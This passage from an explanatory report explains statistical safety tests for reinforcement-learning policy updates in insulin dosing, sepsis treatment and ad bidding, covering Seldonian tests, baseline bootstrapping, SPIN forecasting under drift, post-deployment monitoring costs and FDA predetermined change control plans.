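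The Seldonian algorithm did not increase low blood sugar in any of its 200 trials. It made its first changes after about one month of data, and after about five months it made a change in every trial. The wait was only a small drawback, because the standard method needed about 75 days of data before 95% of its choices were safe, and by then the Seldonian algorithm was often making changes too.

By the rule of three, 200 trials without a failure suggest a failure rate below about 1.5% for this patient. The formal guarantee is weaker because it relies on the *t*-test, which makes it approximate. The researchers also reduced the noise in their estimates by using a second simulated patient who responded much like the first. A doctor may not have such a good model of a real patient. Without the second simulated patient, harmful changes were more common but still well below 5%. In shorter runs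 on all ten of the simulator's adults, the algorithm again stayed within the limit, while the standard method often did not. No real patient has tested these settings, and Thomas and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration, not a treatment ready for use.

### Harms left out, and "no solution found"

The new settings increased the time the patient spent with high blood sugar. The researchers had asked the algorithm to limit only low blood sugar, and it did. If nobody thinks to specify a harm, the only protection against it is whatever weight it has in the reward.

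When the researchers limited high blood sugar instead, all 27 regions either broke the limit or lowered the return. The algorithm correctly reported "no solution found" in every trial. But it reports the same result when a good policy exists and there is too little data to prove it, so a doctor can't tell from the result whether to collect more data or give up on the candidates.

The outcome also depends on the doctor's initial range of settings. Starting from a worse range, with CR between 20 and 30 and CF between 5 and 10, the algorithm found settings that reduced both high and low blood sugar.

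Testing for rare harms takes far more data. The original measure of harm counted every reading below 108 mg/dL, so most days provided some information. When the researchers counted only time below 70 mg/dL, the algorithm took longer to make a change. A severe low may occur on one day in a hundred. Suppose new settings would halve that rate, and a quarter of the recorded days used those settings. With a 95% bound on each rate, even a 50% chance of passing the test would require about 6,300 days of records, or 17 years. If the harm occurred on one day in ten, about 590 days would give the same chance.

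The experiment in the Seldonian Toolkit tutorial used a different simulator and patient, and needed more data than the original. The algorithm began returning solutions with about 15 days of data, but needed about 1,000 days, or nearly three years, to return one every time. In 100 trials, none of its solutions broke the limit on hypoglycaemia. Without the limit or the test, the same search sometimes returned solutions that broke it, even with 100 days of data. The tutorial set the limit using 5,000 simulated days under the doctor's original range, which gave the algorithm a far more accurate baseline than any clinic could.

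### Changing treatment only where the records are plentiful

Some later methods restrict the changes the software can make to a policy, instead of letting it search freely and testing the result. *Baseline bootstrapping* follows the existing policy wherever the records contain too few examples of an action in a given state. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) extended this to several rewards and required the new policy to do about as well as the existing one on each of them.

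Their version allows small changes even where data are scarce. In every state *x*, the new policy π and the baseline π_b must satisfy

Σ *e*(*x*, *a*) × |π(*a*|*x*) − π_b(*a*|*x*)| ≤ ε

where the sum covers all actions *a*, and *e* is larger for actions with fewer examples. Suppose ε is 0.1, and *e* is 0.1 for each of two common doses and 1 for a rare one. The software may then move up to 50 percentage points of probability from one common dose to the other, but only 9 points from a common dose to the rare one.

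Satija and colleagues tested this on the records of 20,954 sepsis patients, using the AI Clinician's 750 states and 25 doses. One reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death. The other subtracted 10 points each time the policy chose a treatment that appeared fewer than ten times in the training data for the patient's state. The table gives the estimated results when the software optimised for survival alone and when it weighted both rewards equally.

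| Policy | Survival score | Penalty for rare treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Ordinary method, survival alone | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Baseline bootstrapping, survival alone | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Ordinary method, both rewards | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| Baseline bootstrapping, both rewards | 86.8 | 2.5 |

When survival was the only goal, the ordinary method used twice as many rare treatments as the doctors, and its score implied that almost nobody would die. Baseline bootstrapping kept rare treatments at the doctors' level, and its estimated gain was small. With both rewards, the two methods gave nearly the same result, so most of the improvement came from choosing the reward well. The advantage of baseline bootstrapping is that it also gave reasonable results when the reward was badly chosen.

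Baseline bootstrapping with both rewards also recommended vasopressors less often. Doctors usually gave none in 722 of the 750 states. The ordinary method, when aimed at survival alone, recommended them in 562 of those 722 states, while baseline bootstrapping with both rewards recommended them in 93. Deleting rare treatments from the data was not a good substitute for baseline bootstrapping. When the researchers removed every treatment with fewer than 100 examples, the ordinary method's survival score fell to 11.3, far below the doctors' score.

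These scores are estimates from old records. Without the discount for delay, a score of 86.8 would mean about 7% of patients died, compared with 18% under the doctors, which is hard to believe. The formal guarantee is also weak. For this survival reward, it limits the loss to 10,000 × ε points, so an ε of 0.01 would permit a loss of 100 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Satija and colleagues warn readers not to treat the policies as ready for intensive care.

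### Leaving most decisions to the doctor

*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) restricts changes further. Its method, Decision Points RL, recommends a treatment only if doctors have used it often enough on similar patients and those patients did at least as well as similar patients overall. Otherwise it returns "defer", and the doctor decides as usual.

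For intensive care patients with low blood pressure, the researchers required at least 50 examples of a treatment before the software could recommend it, and the software deferred to the doctors more than 95% of the time. Of the four learning methods they compared, this was the only one with a higher estimated value than the doctors' own decisions. It made so few recommendations that a doctor could review each one, which is harder with a policy that recommends every dose.

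Deferring also avoids a practical problem with baseline bootstrapping, which requires the probability that doctors would choose each treatment. In a simulated maze, baseline bootstrapping's worst results deteriorated when it had to estimate those probabilities. Decision Points RL does not need them for learning. Researchers still need them to evaluate the finished policy on old records, but not to test it by running it silently alongside doctors.

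Sharma and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse than the doctors their policy can be:

(*V* / (1 − γ)) × √(ln(*C*/δ) / *N*)

*V* is the highest possible return, *N* is the number of examples required, and *C* is the number of state and treatment combinations with at least *N* examples. The discount factor γ is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. Earlier limits grew with the total number of possible combinations, so this limit is much tighter when doctors use only a few of them.

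The limit on the loss can still be too loose to help. If *V* is 1, γ is 0.9, *C* is 100, δ is 0.05 and *N* is 50, the limit is 3.9, although the largest possible loss is 1. Reducing the limit to 0.1 would take about 76,000 examples of each combination. In practice, the protection comes from making only a few changes, which doctors can check.

In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out that a series of familiar treatments can still lead to a patient condition that is rare in the records. Their method therefore keeps the whole predicted course of treatment, including the patient's condition, within the range the data cover. It also sets limits based on medical knowledge, which helps where doctors in the records gave unsafe treatments.

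On the Boston sepsis records, the policy's estimated death rate was 78% lower than the doctors'. A reduction of that size would lower a 20% death rate to about 4%, which is an even larger improvement than the AI Clinician's developers estimated. Because the estimate is so good, the evaluation should be checked before anyone trusts the policy.

### Better tests for a simple cutoff

When a policy involves only one decision per person, statisticians can make the test itself more sensitive. In *CSPI-MT*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024), several of them at Meta, study policies that treat everyone whose score is above a cutoff, such as showing an advertisement to people with a high predicted chance of clicking. They start from the 2015 method and keep its split of the data, with one-fifth used to choose a policy and four-fifths to test it.

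The older test compares a candidate policy with a fixed performance floor, which ignores uncertainty in the baseline's performance. Cho and colleagues estimate the difference between the two policies directly. For example, if the new policy moves a treatment cutoff from 50 to 60, only people with scores in between are treated differently, so everyone else's outcomes add no noise to the comparison. They further reduce the noise by using a model to predict outcomes from what they know about each person.

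Their second method tests several cutoffs at once, because the one that looks best in a small training set may fail. Dividing δ equally among the cutoffs, as in the insulin experiment, would be needlessly strict, because cutoffs of 60 and 61 treat almost the same people and their estimates tend to be wrong together. The method accounts for this correlation when it widens the margins.

Cho and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data and on a French experiment with 33,797 unemployed people, where the outcome was finding work within six months. The allowed error rate was 5%. In two simulations, both new methods approved an improvement more than twice as often as the 2015 method with a *t*-test, and on the French data they did so about 50% more often. The older method with an exact bound approved nothing, although at least half of the candidates were better than the baseline.

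The more sensitive test also lets through more bad policies. When no candidate is better than the baseline, a worse policy will pass a test with an actual error rate of 5% about once in twenty attempts, but will almost never pass an overcautious test. The new guarantee is also exact only in the limit of infinite data, although the error rate stayed close to its target with moderate samples. A company changing an advertising cutoff may accept these risks, but a hospital would probably want a smaller δ.

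## When patients and markets change over time

A policy can pass a fair test on old records and still do harm if patients or markets have since changed. The tests described so far assume the problem is *stationary*, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same chance of each result. In a *non-stationary* problem, those chances change over time. Chandak and colleagues argue that real problems are rarely stationary, and that medicine and advertising are especially prone to change because they involve people.

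### How an improvement becomes a bad update

Sensitivity to insulin varies over time. Suppose a patient's CF is 20 and an update lowers her CR from 12 to 10, the right value for her. Before a meal with 90 grams of carbohydrate, the new setting gives 9 units and brings her back to 108 mg/dL. The old setting would give 7.5 units and leave her at about 138 mg/dL.

She then takes up running and becomes a quarter more sensitive to insulin, so one unit now covers 12.5 grams and lowers her glucose by 25 mg/dL. The right dose for the same meal is now 7.2 units. The policy hasn't changed since it passed its test, and the new setting still gives 9 units, which lowers her glucose to about 63 mg/dL. She would now be safer without the update, because the old setting would leave her at about 100.

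In sepsis, the other care patients receive can change after a policy is trained. The AI Clinician's training records end in 2012. Suppose emergency departments used to give septic patients two litres of fluid before sending them to intensive care, and now give one. A policy that learned to withhold further fluid on arrival could leave today's patients with too little. Treatments can also change the patients. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023) note in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* that public health evolves in response to the treatments available in earlier years.

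Advertisers face changes in demand and competition. Tastes in music differ between weekdays and weekends and from season to season, as Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*. Rivals can raise their bids within days, and a platform can change the auction rules overnight, as Google did in 2019.

Ordinary margins of error leave these changes out. For problems with one decision at a time, *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) proves that

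error in the estimate ≤ statistical margin + 2 × drift

where the drift is the furthest an action's average result moved during the period. If the margin is 0.02 and the average moved by 0.05, the estimate could be wrong by as much as 0.12. More data from the same period would shrink the margin but not the drift, and going further back for data could make the drift larger.

### Forecasting each policy's performance

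Chandak and colleagues developed SPIN (safe policy improvement for non-stationary settings), which compares the candidate and the baseline on forecasts of their future performance instead of on their average past performance.

No forecast is possible if anything can change at any time. The usual remedy is to assume that the environment changes only a little from one episode to the next, but Chandak and colleagues show that this isn't enough. Under that assumption, a policy's expected return can change between consecutive episodes by up to

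γ*R*ε_P / (1 − γ)² + ε_R / (1 − γ)

*R* is the largest possible reward, and γ is the discount factor. ε_P limits how much the next-state probabilities can change, and ε_R limits how much the average reward can change. If *R* is 1, γ is 0.99 and both changes are at most 0.01, the formula allows the return to change by up to 100, when returns can only range from −100 to 100.

The SPIN algorithm relies on the assumption that each policy's performance follows a smooth curve over time, plus random noise that is independent from one episode to the next. It first uses importance sampling to estimate how each policy would have done in every past episode, then fits a curve to those estimates and extends it into the future.

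The invented estimates below show why this matters. They are the scores, out of 100, that two policies would have had in each of the past six months.

| Month | Candidate | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 59 |
| 2 | 77 | 63 |
| 3 | 79 | 61 |
| 4 | 71 | 64 |
| 5 | 73 | 62 |
| 6 | 63 | 66 |
| Average | 75 | 62.5 |
| Forecast for month 7 | 61 | 66 |

The candidate's average is 12.5 points higher than the baseline's. A *t*-test that ignores the order of the months gives the candidate a lower bound of 66.5 and the baseline an upper bound of 65.0, so the candidate passes. But a straight line fitted to the candidate's scores falls by 4 points a month, while the baseline's line rises by 1. By month 7, the candidate should be about 5 points worse. SPIN also forecasts from a curve fitted to past scores, but it uses combinations of sine and cosine waves, which can follow a seasonal cycle as well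 as a trend.

### Measuring the uncertainty with the wild bootstrap

A forecast from six noisy estimates could easily be wrong, and the historical data contain only one series of months to learn from. SPIN therefore creates alternative series with a method called the *wild bootstrap*.

The candidate's scores differ from its fitted line by +2, −4, +2, −2, +4 and −2. The wild bootstrap independently reverses the sign of each month's difference with probability 1/2. If it reverses months 2, 4 and 5, the scores become 87, 85, 79, 75, 65 and 63, and a new line fitted to them gives a forecast of 57 instead of 61. Across the 64 possible combinations of signs, the candidate's forecasts range from 56 to 66 and the baseline's from about 63.5 to 68.5.

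SPIN adopts the candidate only if the lower bound on its forecast is above the upper bound on the baseline's. With a 5% target, each bound may be wrong 2.5% of the time. In the example, the candidate's lower bound is about 56 and the baseline's upper bound is about 68, so SPIN keeps the baseline.

The coin tosses change only the sign of each difference, so a month with a noisy estimate stays noisy. An ordinary bootstrap that shuffled the differences across months would lose the information about which months are noisy. This information matters because importance sampling gives much noisier estimates for some episodes than for others, particularly when different policies were in use at different times.

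The bounds in the example come directly from the spread of the forecasts. SPIN uses this method while searching for a candidate because it is quick. For the final test, on separate data, it uses a more accurate version that also adjusts for how noisy each simulated series is. Chandak and colleagues prove that the error rate of the resulting intervals approaches the intended rate as the number of episodes grows, but they don't prove that the intervals achieve that rate with a limited number of episodes.

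Approval is also temporary. In the experiments, SPIN collected two to eight new episodes, then searched for a new candidate policy and tested it. If the candidate failed, SPIN returned to the original baseline. This is a sensible precaution, but the baseline, such as a doctor's first prescription, may itself have become dangerous by then.

### What happened in the simulations

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN in two simulations. In one, software recommended products to a customer whose interest in each product rose and fell seasonally. In the other, it adjusted CR and CF for a virtual patient with type 1 diabetes, whose insulin sensitivity and other bodily characteristics swung back and forth between two known settings. Both baselines were close to the best policy at the start. The researchers varied the speed of the changes and set the tolerated rate of bad updates at 5%.

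For comparison, they used an algorithm based on the 2015 test, which averages performance over past episodes. They also ran a version that forecast performance but had no safety test. The table shows how often each method used a policy worse than the baseline in the recommender.

| Method | No drift | Slow drift | Medium drift | Fast drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test that assumes no change | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
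| SPIN | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

SPIN did far better than the alternatives under drift, although it missed the 5% target at the two higher speeds. The figures average 1,000 combinations of algorithm settings with ten runs each, so the misses are unlikely to be due to chance. One possible cause is that SPIN, like the 2015 algorithm, reuses old test data. Another is that the researchers deliberately included settings with too few waves to fit the true trend. When they used a quarter of the data for testing instead of half, the rates under drift fell to between 3.6% and 5.4%, but SPIN also improved less on the baseline.

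SPIN's caution reduced its average improvement over the baseline only when there was no drift. In that case it improved by 0.62 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.85 for the test that assumes no change. With slow drift, SPIN improved by 0.28 and the other test by 0.12. Removing the safety test did not help much. Under drift, the version without one improved on the baseline by 0.16 to 0.22, compared with 0.18 to 0.28 for SPIN.

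### Why slow drift was the most deceptive

In the recommender, the test that ignored change did the most harm when change was slow. Under slow drift, its margins were narrow enough for policies to pass based on results that no longer applied. Fast drift made the rewards fluctuate more, which widened the margins, so fewer updates passed and the baseline stayed in use.

The same thing happens in the invented example. If the candidate's scores fell by 8 points a month instead of 4, around the same average of 75, its lower bound in the *t*-test would drop from 66.5 to 59. The candidate would then fail, although the test still doesn't account for the trend.

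Small changes can also escape monitoring after a test. *Available Guardrails* (2026), which studies classifiers that can decline to answer, reports that monitoring detected only 11.3% of a 2.5% shift in outcomes within 2,000 checks.

### The diabetes result

In the diabetes simulation, SPIN and the test that assumes no change improved treatment by similar amounts, but only SPIN kept the rate of bad updates near the 5% target. The other test exceeded that rate when the patient's body was changing. It sometimes found better policies than SPIN, but its bad updates cancelled out the extra benefit.

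Diabetes was a harder test for SPIN because it can violate the method's main assumption. Insulin sensitivity and the other characteristics that changed affect a policy's performance through complicated equations, so nobody knows what curve that performance follows, and a few waves may fit it only roughly. The result suggests that SPIN can tolerate some mismatch. It is less precise than the recommender result because the researchers could do only one run for each combination of settings and had to estimate from simulated days whether a policy was really worse.

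Sepsis, which neither simulation included, would be especially difficult for SPIN. Importance sampling estimates are already very noisy when they pool data from thousands of patients, and SPIN needs a separate estimate for each episode before it can fit a trend.

### Sudden changes and regular patterns

SPIN's guarantee does not cover sudden changes, such as a new auction rule. A smooth curve fitted across the change would mix results from two different markets. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) offers a test of whether the best policy has changed and a way to find the most recent change. Researchers can then learn from the records since that point. This helps only after enough new records have accumulated, and until then a patient or an advertiser is exposed to the change.

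Some abrupt changes recur on a schedule. To predict how a policy will do next Saturday, Shimizu and colleagues give extra weight to records from past Saturdays and use a model to estimate what else may have changed. If the records cover every day of the week equally, each Saturday record gets seven times its usual weight and the other days contribute only through the model. Their method predicted future performance better than existing methods on synthetic and real recommendation data. But it handles single decisions, and a bidder with a fixed budget has to make a series of them. It also can't account for a change that has no counterpart in the past.

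Shimizu and colleagues criticise the kind of trend-fitting that SPIN builds on. Dividing the records into many short periods leaves little data in each, and a period's number alone may be of little use for predicting what comes next. Regular patterns avoid part of this problem if they continue.

### Changes that the policy causes

SPIN also assumes that the policy's own actions don't cause drift. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues describe a robot that earns 8 points a day by walking or 10 by running, but running wears out its motors and lowers the rewards for both. If each day of running cuts later rewards by 2%, running earns about 227 points over thirty days, while walking earns 240. Running still earns more on any single day, so a method that attributes the wear to outside causes will keep choosing it. A bidding policy could create the same problem if it won more impressions at first but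 provoked rivals into raising their bids.

The OPEN method uses importance sampling twice, once to estimate how the candidate policy would have done in each episode and again to estimate how using it would have changed the next episode. It assumes that this effect follows a fixed rule, so that a policy's next performance can be predicted from its current performance and the policy now in use.

The researchers tested OPEN on the robot, a car whose engine wears out, air ambulances and simulated diabetes. Its predictions were generally more accurate than those of a trend-fitting method like SPIN's. This was true even in the diabetes simulation, where outside factors caused the drift, because the trend-fitting method was sensitive to the number of waves it used. But OPEN's double weighting can make noise worse. If three high doses in one episode carry a weight of 64, two such episodes in a row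 carry a weight of 4,096. OPEN only evaluates policies, and the researchers left choosing better ones to future work.

### Other guarantees, and what they assume

Noise would be less of a problem if researchers could safely reuse more of their old data. *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments* (Liu, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) adapts a technique from survey sampling to do this. The resulting estimates of present and future performance were more accurate in simulated recommendation systems, and their confidence intervals are valid for large samples.

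Other methods give guarantees about averages. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) gives valid bounds on a policy's average performance so far, even when that performance changes. In the invented example, those bounds would surround the candidate's past average of 75, not its forecast of 61. *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (2026) limits the average loss over repeated deployments when only a few parts of the environment change. Nine deployments with no loss and one with a loss of 1 would average 0.1, so a low average can still include one very bad deployment.

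A simpler approach is to demand a larger improvement. *InvEvolve* (2026), which studies inventory policies, sets a limit on how much results could differ between replayed data and actual use. If they could differ by up to 3 points, a candidate policy must beat the baseline by at least 3 points in the replay, after allowing for noise. This can cover sudden changes as well as gradual ones, but only if their effect stays within the limit, which someone has to choose before knowing what the changes will be.

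Measurements can change even when the patient doesn't. A glucose sensor that reads 20 mg/dL too high all day would add one unit to every meal dose for a patient with a correction factor of 20. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (Ada, Martius and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that predicts such errors from earlier ones and corrects them using how readings respond to actions. The method improved scores on standard simulated tasks, but it puts no limit on the chance of a bad update.

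A policy can also fail when it is used on a different patient. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained eight algorithms with safety limits on simulated diabetes patients, using one patient for each policy. When the policies were tested on other patients, time in the target glucose range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points for seven of the eight algorithms. The eighth performed badly on all patients. The experiment compared different patients rather than one patient over time, but a change in a patient's insulin sensitivity may cause a similar problem.

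Kwon and colleagues recovered much of the loss in some groups by adding software that predicts glucose up to two hours ahead and discourages doses likely to cause trouble. The software's guarantee depends on those predictions staying accurate, and an unannounced meal or acute stress could make them wrong.

Even recent guarantees can depend on the environment staying the same. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use data from a safe policy to decide how much more likely a new policy may make any action than the safe policy does. Their method keeps the expected rate of harm below a limit the user chooses, and unlike SPIN's guarantee, theirs holds with finite data. But it assumes that past and future differ only in the new policy's choices, which, as they note, is true only if the environment is stationary.

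## Checking before deployment compared with correcting afterwards

All these guarantees depend on assumptions that can fail. An alternative, which may be simpler, is to release an update, watch the results and reverse the update if they get worse. This works when harm appears quickly, people can trace it to the update, and someone can repair it. Diabetes care, sepsis treatment and ad bidding differ greatly in these respects.

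| | Insulin dosing | Sepsis treatment | Ad bidding |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon harm appears | Low glucose within hours, damage from high glucose after years | Dangerous blood pressure within minutes or hours, deaths over days or weeks | Overspending within minutes, lost sales by the end of the day |
| Whether it can be undone | Sugar corrects a mild low, but a severe one can kill | Not if the patient dies | Partly, through refunds |
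| Who bears it | The patient | The patient | The advertiser, and rivals who pay higher prices |
| Whether it can be traced to the policy | Often, from glucose readings and recorded doses, though meals and exercise also matter | Rarely for one patient, so it takes a comparison of large groups | Usually, by comparing randomly chosen advertisers |
| Whether a small live test is acceptable | With consent, dose limits and supervision | Only as an approved clinical trial | Usually, with limits on spending |

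Correction afterwards is least suitable for sepsis, where the worst harm is permanent and a single death reveals almost nothing about the policy.

### The cost of finding out from deaths

Suppose 20% of sepsis patients die under the existing policy and an update raises this to 23%. To detect the difference, hospitals could assign patients at random to the old or the new policy. The number of patients they need in each group is

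*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two death rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The answer here is about 2,940 patients in each group. By then the update has caused about 88 extra deaths, and there is still a one-in-five chance that the comparison misses the harm.

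A milder harm costs more lives to detect, as the same formula shows.

| Death rate after the update | Patients needed in each group | Extra deaths among those treated |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 290 | 29 |
| 25% | 1,090 | 55 |
| 23% | 2,940 | 88 |
| 21% | 25,580 | 256 |

Halving the difference in death rates roughly quadruples the number of patients needed to detect it but halves the added risk to each, so the expected number of extra deaths roughly doubles.

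Checking the results partway through would, on average, reveal the harm sooner. Two checks at the usual 5% level would raise the chance of a false alarm to about 8%, so each check has to use a stricter level of about 2.9%. To detect a rise in the death rate from 20% to 23%, the checks would come after about 1,630 and 3,260 patients in each group. The first check has a 46% chance of detecting the harm, after about 49 extra deaths. If it doesn't, there would be about 98 extra deaths by the second check. On average, there would be about 75 extra deaths, compared with 88 for a single test at the end.

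Fifty hospitals that each treat 200 sepsis patients a year would need seven months to enrol the 5,880 patients for the single test. If they judged the policy by survival at 90 days, as the AI Clinician's developers did, the last results would arrive three months later. If the hospitals kept enrolling patients while they waited, another 1,230 would receive the update, and about 37 more would die because of it.

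Hospitals could instead give everyone the update and compare the death rate with past years. If they knew the old rate was exactly 20%, they would need only about 1,440 patients, and there would be 43 extra deaths. But they would blame the update for deaths caused by a bad flu season, or credit it with an improvement that came from better nursing.

### One night of insulin, one day of advertising

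An insulin update can harm a patient before there is enough data for any statistical test. Someone who takes too much insulin at bedtime could have severely low blood sugar before morning, so a doctor who reverses the update the next day may be too late.

One precaution is to limit how much each update can change a dose. For Bastani's simulated patient 17, the software's new setting would have raised a 2-unit dose to 8.6 units at once, when the right dose was 2.7. If each weekly update could raise the dose by at most 10%, the dose would rise to 2.2 units, then 2.4, 2.7 and 2.9. The patient's doctor would have several weeks of readings before the dose became much too high. Small steps can still add up to a large error, so the software also needs a limit on the total change between reviews.

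Statistical tests are harder to rely on when updates are frequent. With weekly updates, keeping the chance of at least one bad update in a year to 5% requires keeping the chance for each update to about 0.1%. A week of readings from one patient is unlikely to provide that much certainty.

In bidding, a platform can try a policy on a few advertisers for a day. Suppose each normally wins $100 of value a day, with a standard deviation of $50. An update that wastes the budget by noon, as in the earlier example, would cost each advertiser $44. A comparison with about 20 advertisers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting this loss within a day, and the group given the update would lose about $900 in total. Detecting a 3% loss with the same probability would take about 4,400 advertisers in each group and cost the updated group about $13,000, or only $3 each. The platform could promise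 in advance to refund any loss.

A daily budget is not a sufficient safeguard, because the update in that example never exceeded it. A better limit would keep spending from getting more than 10% of the day's budget ahead of an even pace. The update spends twice as fast as usual, so it would reach this limit at about 2:24 a.m. and then have to slow to the normal rate. The money would last until about 9:36 p.m. If the slower spending buys as much as it did under the old policy, the advertiser loses 9% of the day's value instead of 44%. An advertiser who expects a busy morning would need a limit based on an uneven schedule.

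If the first day goes well, the platform can extend the policy to more advertisers in stages. Kuaishou did this with its bidding system, but once every advertisement used the new system, Kuaishou had nothing to compare it with. Keeping 5% of advertisers on the old policy would let a platform continue to monitor the new one, though the comparison would be imperfect because the two groups bid against each other.

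### What a guarantee beforehand adds

The main argument for a guarantee before deployment is that a policy can harm people before there is enough evidence to correct it. Calculating a statistical bound from old records exposes no new patients to the policy. It can also rule out a policy whose harm a single hospital might not notice for decades. The case is weaker in advertising, but Cho and colleagues point out that bad policies also harm marketers through unnecessary changes, lost performance and worse products.

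A guarantee covers only the chosen measure, and only if its assumptions hold. Cho and colleagues' guarantee requires that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome. Bidding can violate this assumption, because advertisers compete for the same impressions. The guarantee also requires that the data include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Sepsis records probably don't, because doctors act on what they see at the bedside, and the records may omit some of it. Finally, everyone must have had some chance of receiving each treatment.

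A 5% error rate limits the chance that a bad policy passes the test, but the share of approved policies that are bad can be much higher. Suppose hospitals test 200 candidate policies over several years, and 180 of them are worse than existing practice. With a 5% error rate, up to nine of the worse policies would be expected to pass. If nine do, and half of the 20 better ones also pass, hospitals approve 19 policies, of which 47% are bad, even though the test rejected 95% of the bad candidates. The bad policies most likely to pass are only slightly worse than existing practice, which also makes them the hardest to detect later. Monitoring therefore remains necessary even after a policy passes a sound test.

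A system that never changes passes every safety test, but keeping it can lead to avoidable deaths. If an update would lower the sepsis death rate from 20% to 17%, delaying it for a year at hospitals with 10,000 sepsis patients would mean 300 more deaths. Cho and colleagues complain that existing methods too often go back to the baseline because their tests miss real improvements. This is a good argument for more sensitive tests and better data. It also supports allowing a higher error rate where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, as in bidding. It doesn't justify releasing a sepsis policy without a test, because an untested policy could cause just as many deaths.

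In medicine, a randomised trial provides stronger evidence than any bound calculated from records. Random assignment tends to balance the groups even on characteristics that nobody recorded, and researchers see what the new policy does to patients. But hospitals can't run a 5,880-patient trial for each of hundreds of candidate policies, so old records are useful for deciding which policy to test in a trial.

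Trial results can also become outdated. Gottesman and colleagues warn that a learned policy may fail at another hospital, or at the same hospital a year later if standards of treatment change. Developers who retrain the policy every month will have replaced it several times before a seven-month trial ends. They can either freeze the policy or have someone review the updating process and limit what it may change. US regulators allow the second approach.

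### US rules for devices that change after approval

In the United States, a manufacturer normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress created an alternative called a *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer describes future changes, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews them along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

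FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts:

- a list of specific changes
- a protocol for making and testing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

The current version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends the same three. The guidance is not binding, but manufacturers must follow a plan once the FDA has authorised it.

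The recommended protocol is similar to the statistical tests in Thomas and colleagues' work. Manufacturers should keep test data separate from training data and set the criteria for passing in advance. If an update fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it should record the result and not implement the update. It may repeat the test if it finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan.

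The FDA also recommends comparing each update with both the original device and the latest version. Suppose a device detects 90% of emergencies, and each update is allowed to lower that by up to 2 percentage points. If the manufacturer compared each update only with the previous version, five updates could bring detection down to 80%. Comparing each update with the original as well would keep detection at 88% or above. Meituan's daily accuracy check compares each new model only with the current one, so it doesn't protect against this kind of gradual decline.

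A similar rule applies to competitors. Many companies get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the maker of that older device has changed it under a plan, the competitor must compare its own device with the version from before those changes, unless the FDA has since cleared the updated one. This keeps changes the FDA has not reviewed individually from becoming the standard for other products.

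The FDA's approach can allow a small loss in one measure in return for a gain in another. In one of its examples, a manufacturer retrains an intensive care monitor to give fewer false alarms. The new version passes if false alarms fall significantly and its ability to detect emergencies stays within a fixed margin of the original's.

The agency will also consider plans for software that updates itself, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on the automatic changes. A plan can allow different changes at different hospitals or for individual patients, so an insulin app that adjusts each person's settings every week could in principle have such a plan. One patient's data would rarely be enough to test each adjustment separately, so the plan would probably have to rely heavily on dose limits.

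Monitoring for harm is still necessary after authorisation. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will track adverse events after each update, how they will detect worse results in particular groups of patients, and whether they have a plan for returning devices to an earlier version. Returning to an earlier version would help if an update made an intensive care monitor less accurate, but it can't undo an insulin overdose.

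The FDA's closest example to a learned dosing policy is software that recommends ventilator settings, which a healthcare provider then enters into the machine. The manufacturer retrains the software for patients with a particular condition, checks the new recommendations against patient outcomes and adverse events, and installs the update only at the hospitals concerned. If the manufacturer follows the plan, it needs no new application. In another version, it must apply again because it has to use a different reference standard from the one in the plan. All the examples are hypothetical, so the guidance does not show whether any authorised device updates its own dosing policy.

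The FDA is also considering how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In August 2026, it asked for comments on a discussion paper about assessing such devices before sale and monitoring them afterwards (FDA, 2026). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper assesses risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. An automatic insulin pump would rank high on both measures. Sepsis software that advises a doctor would rank lower on independence, though its mistakes could be just as serious. The FDA has also said it may require a plan for monitoring the performance of generative AI devices after release.

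Other countries may adopt similar rules for planned changes. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has issued guidance on plans for software changes, to make national rules more alike.

### The European position in late 2026

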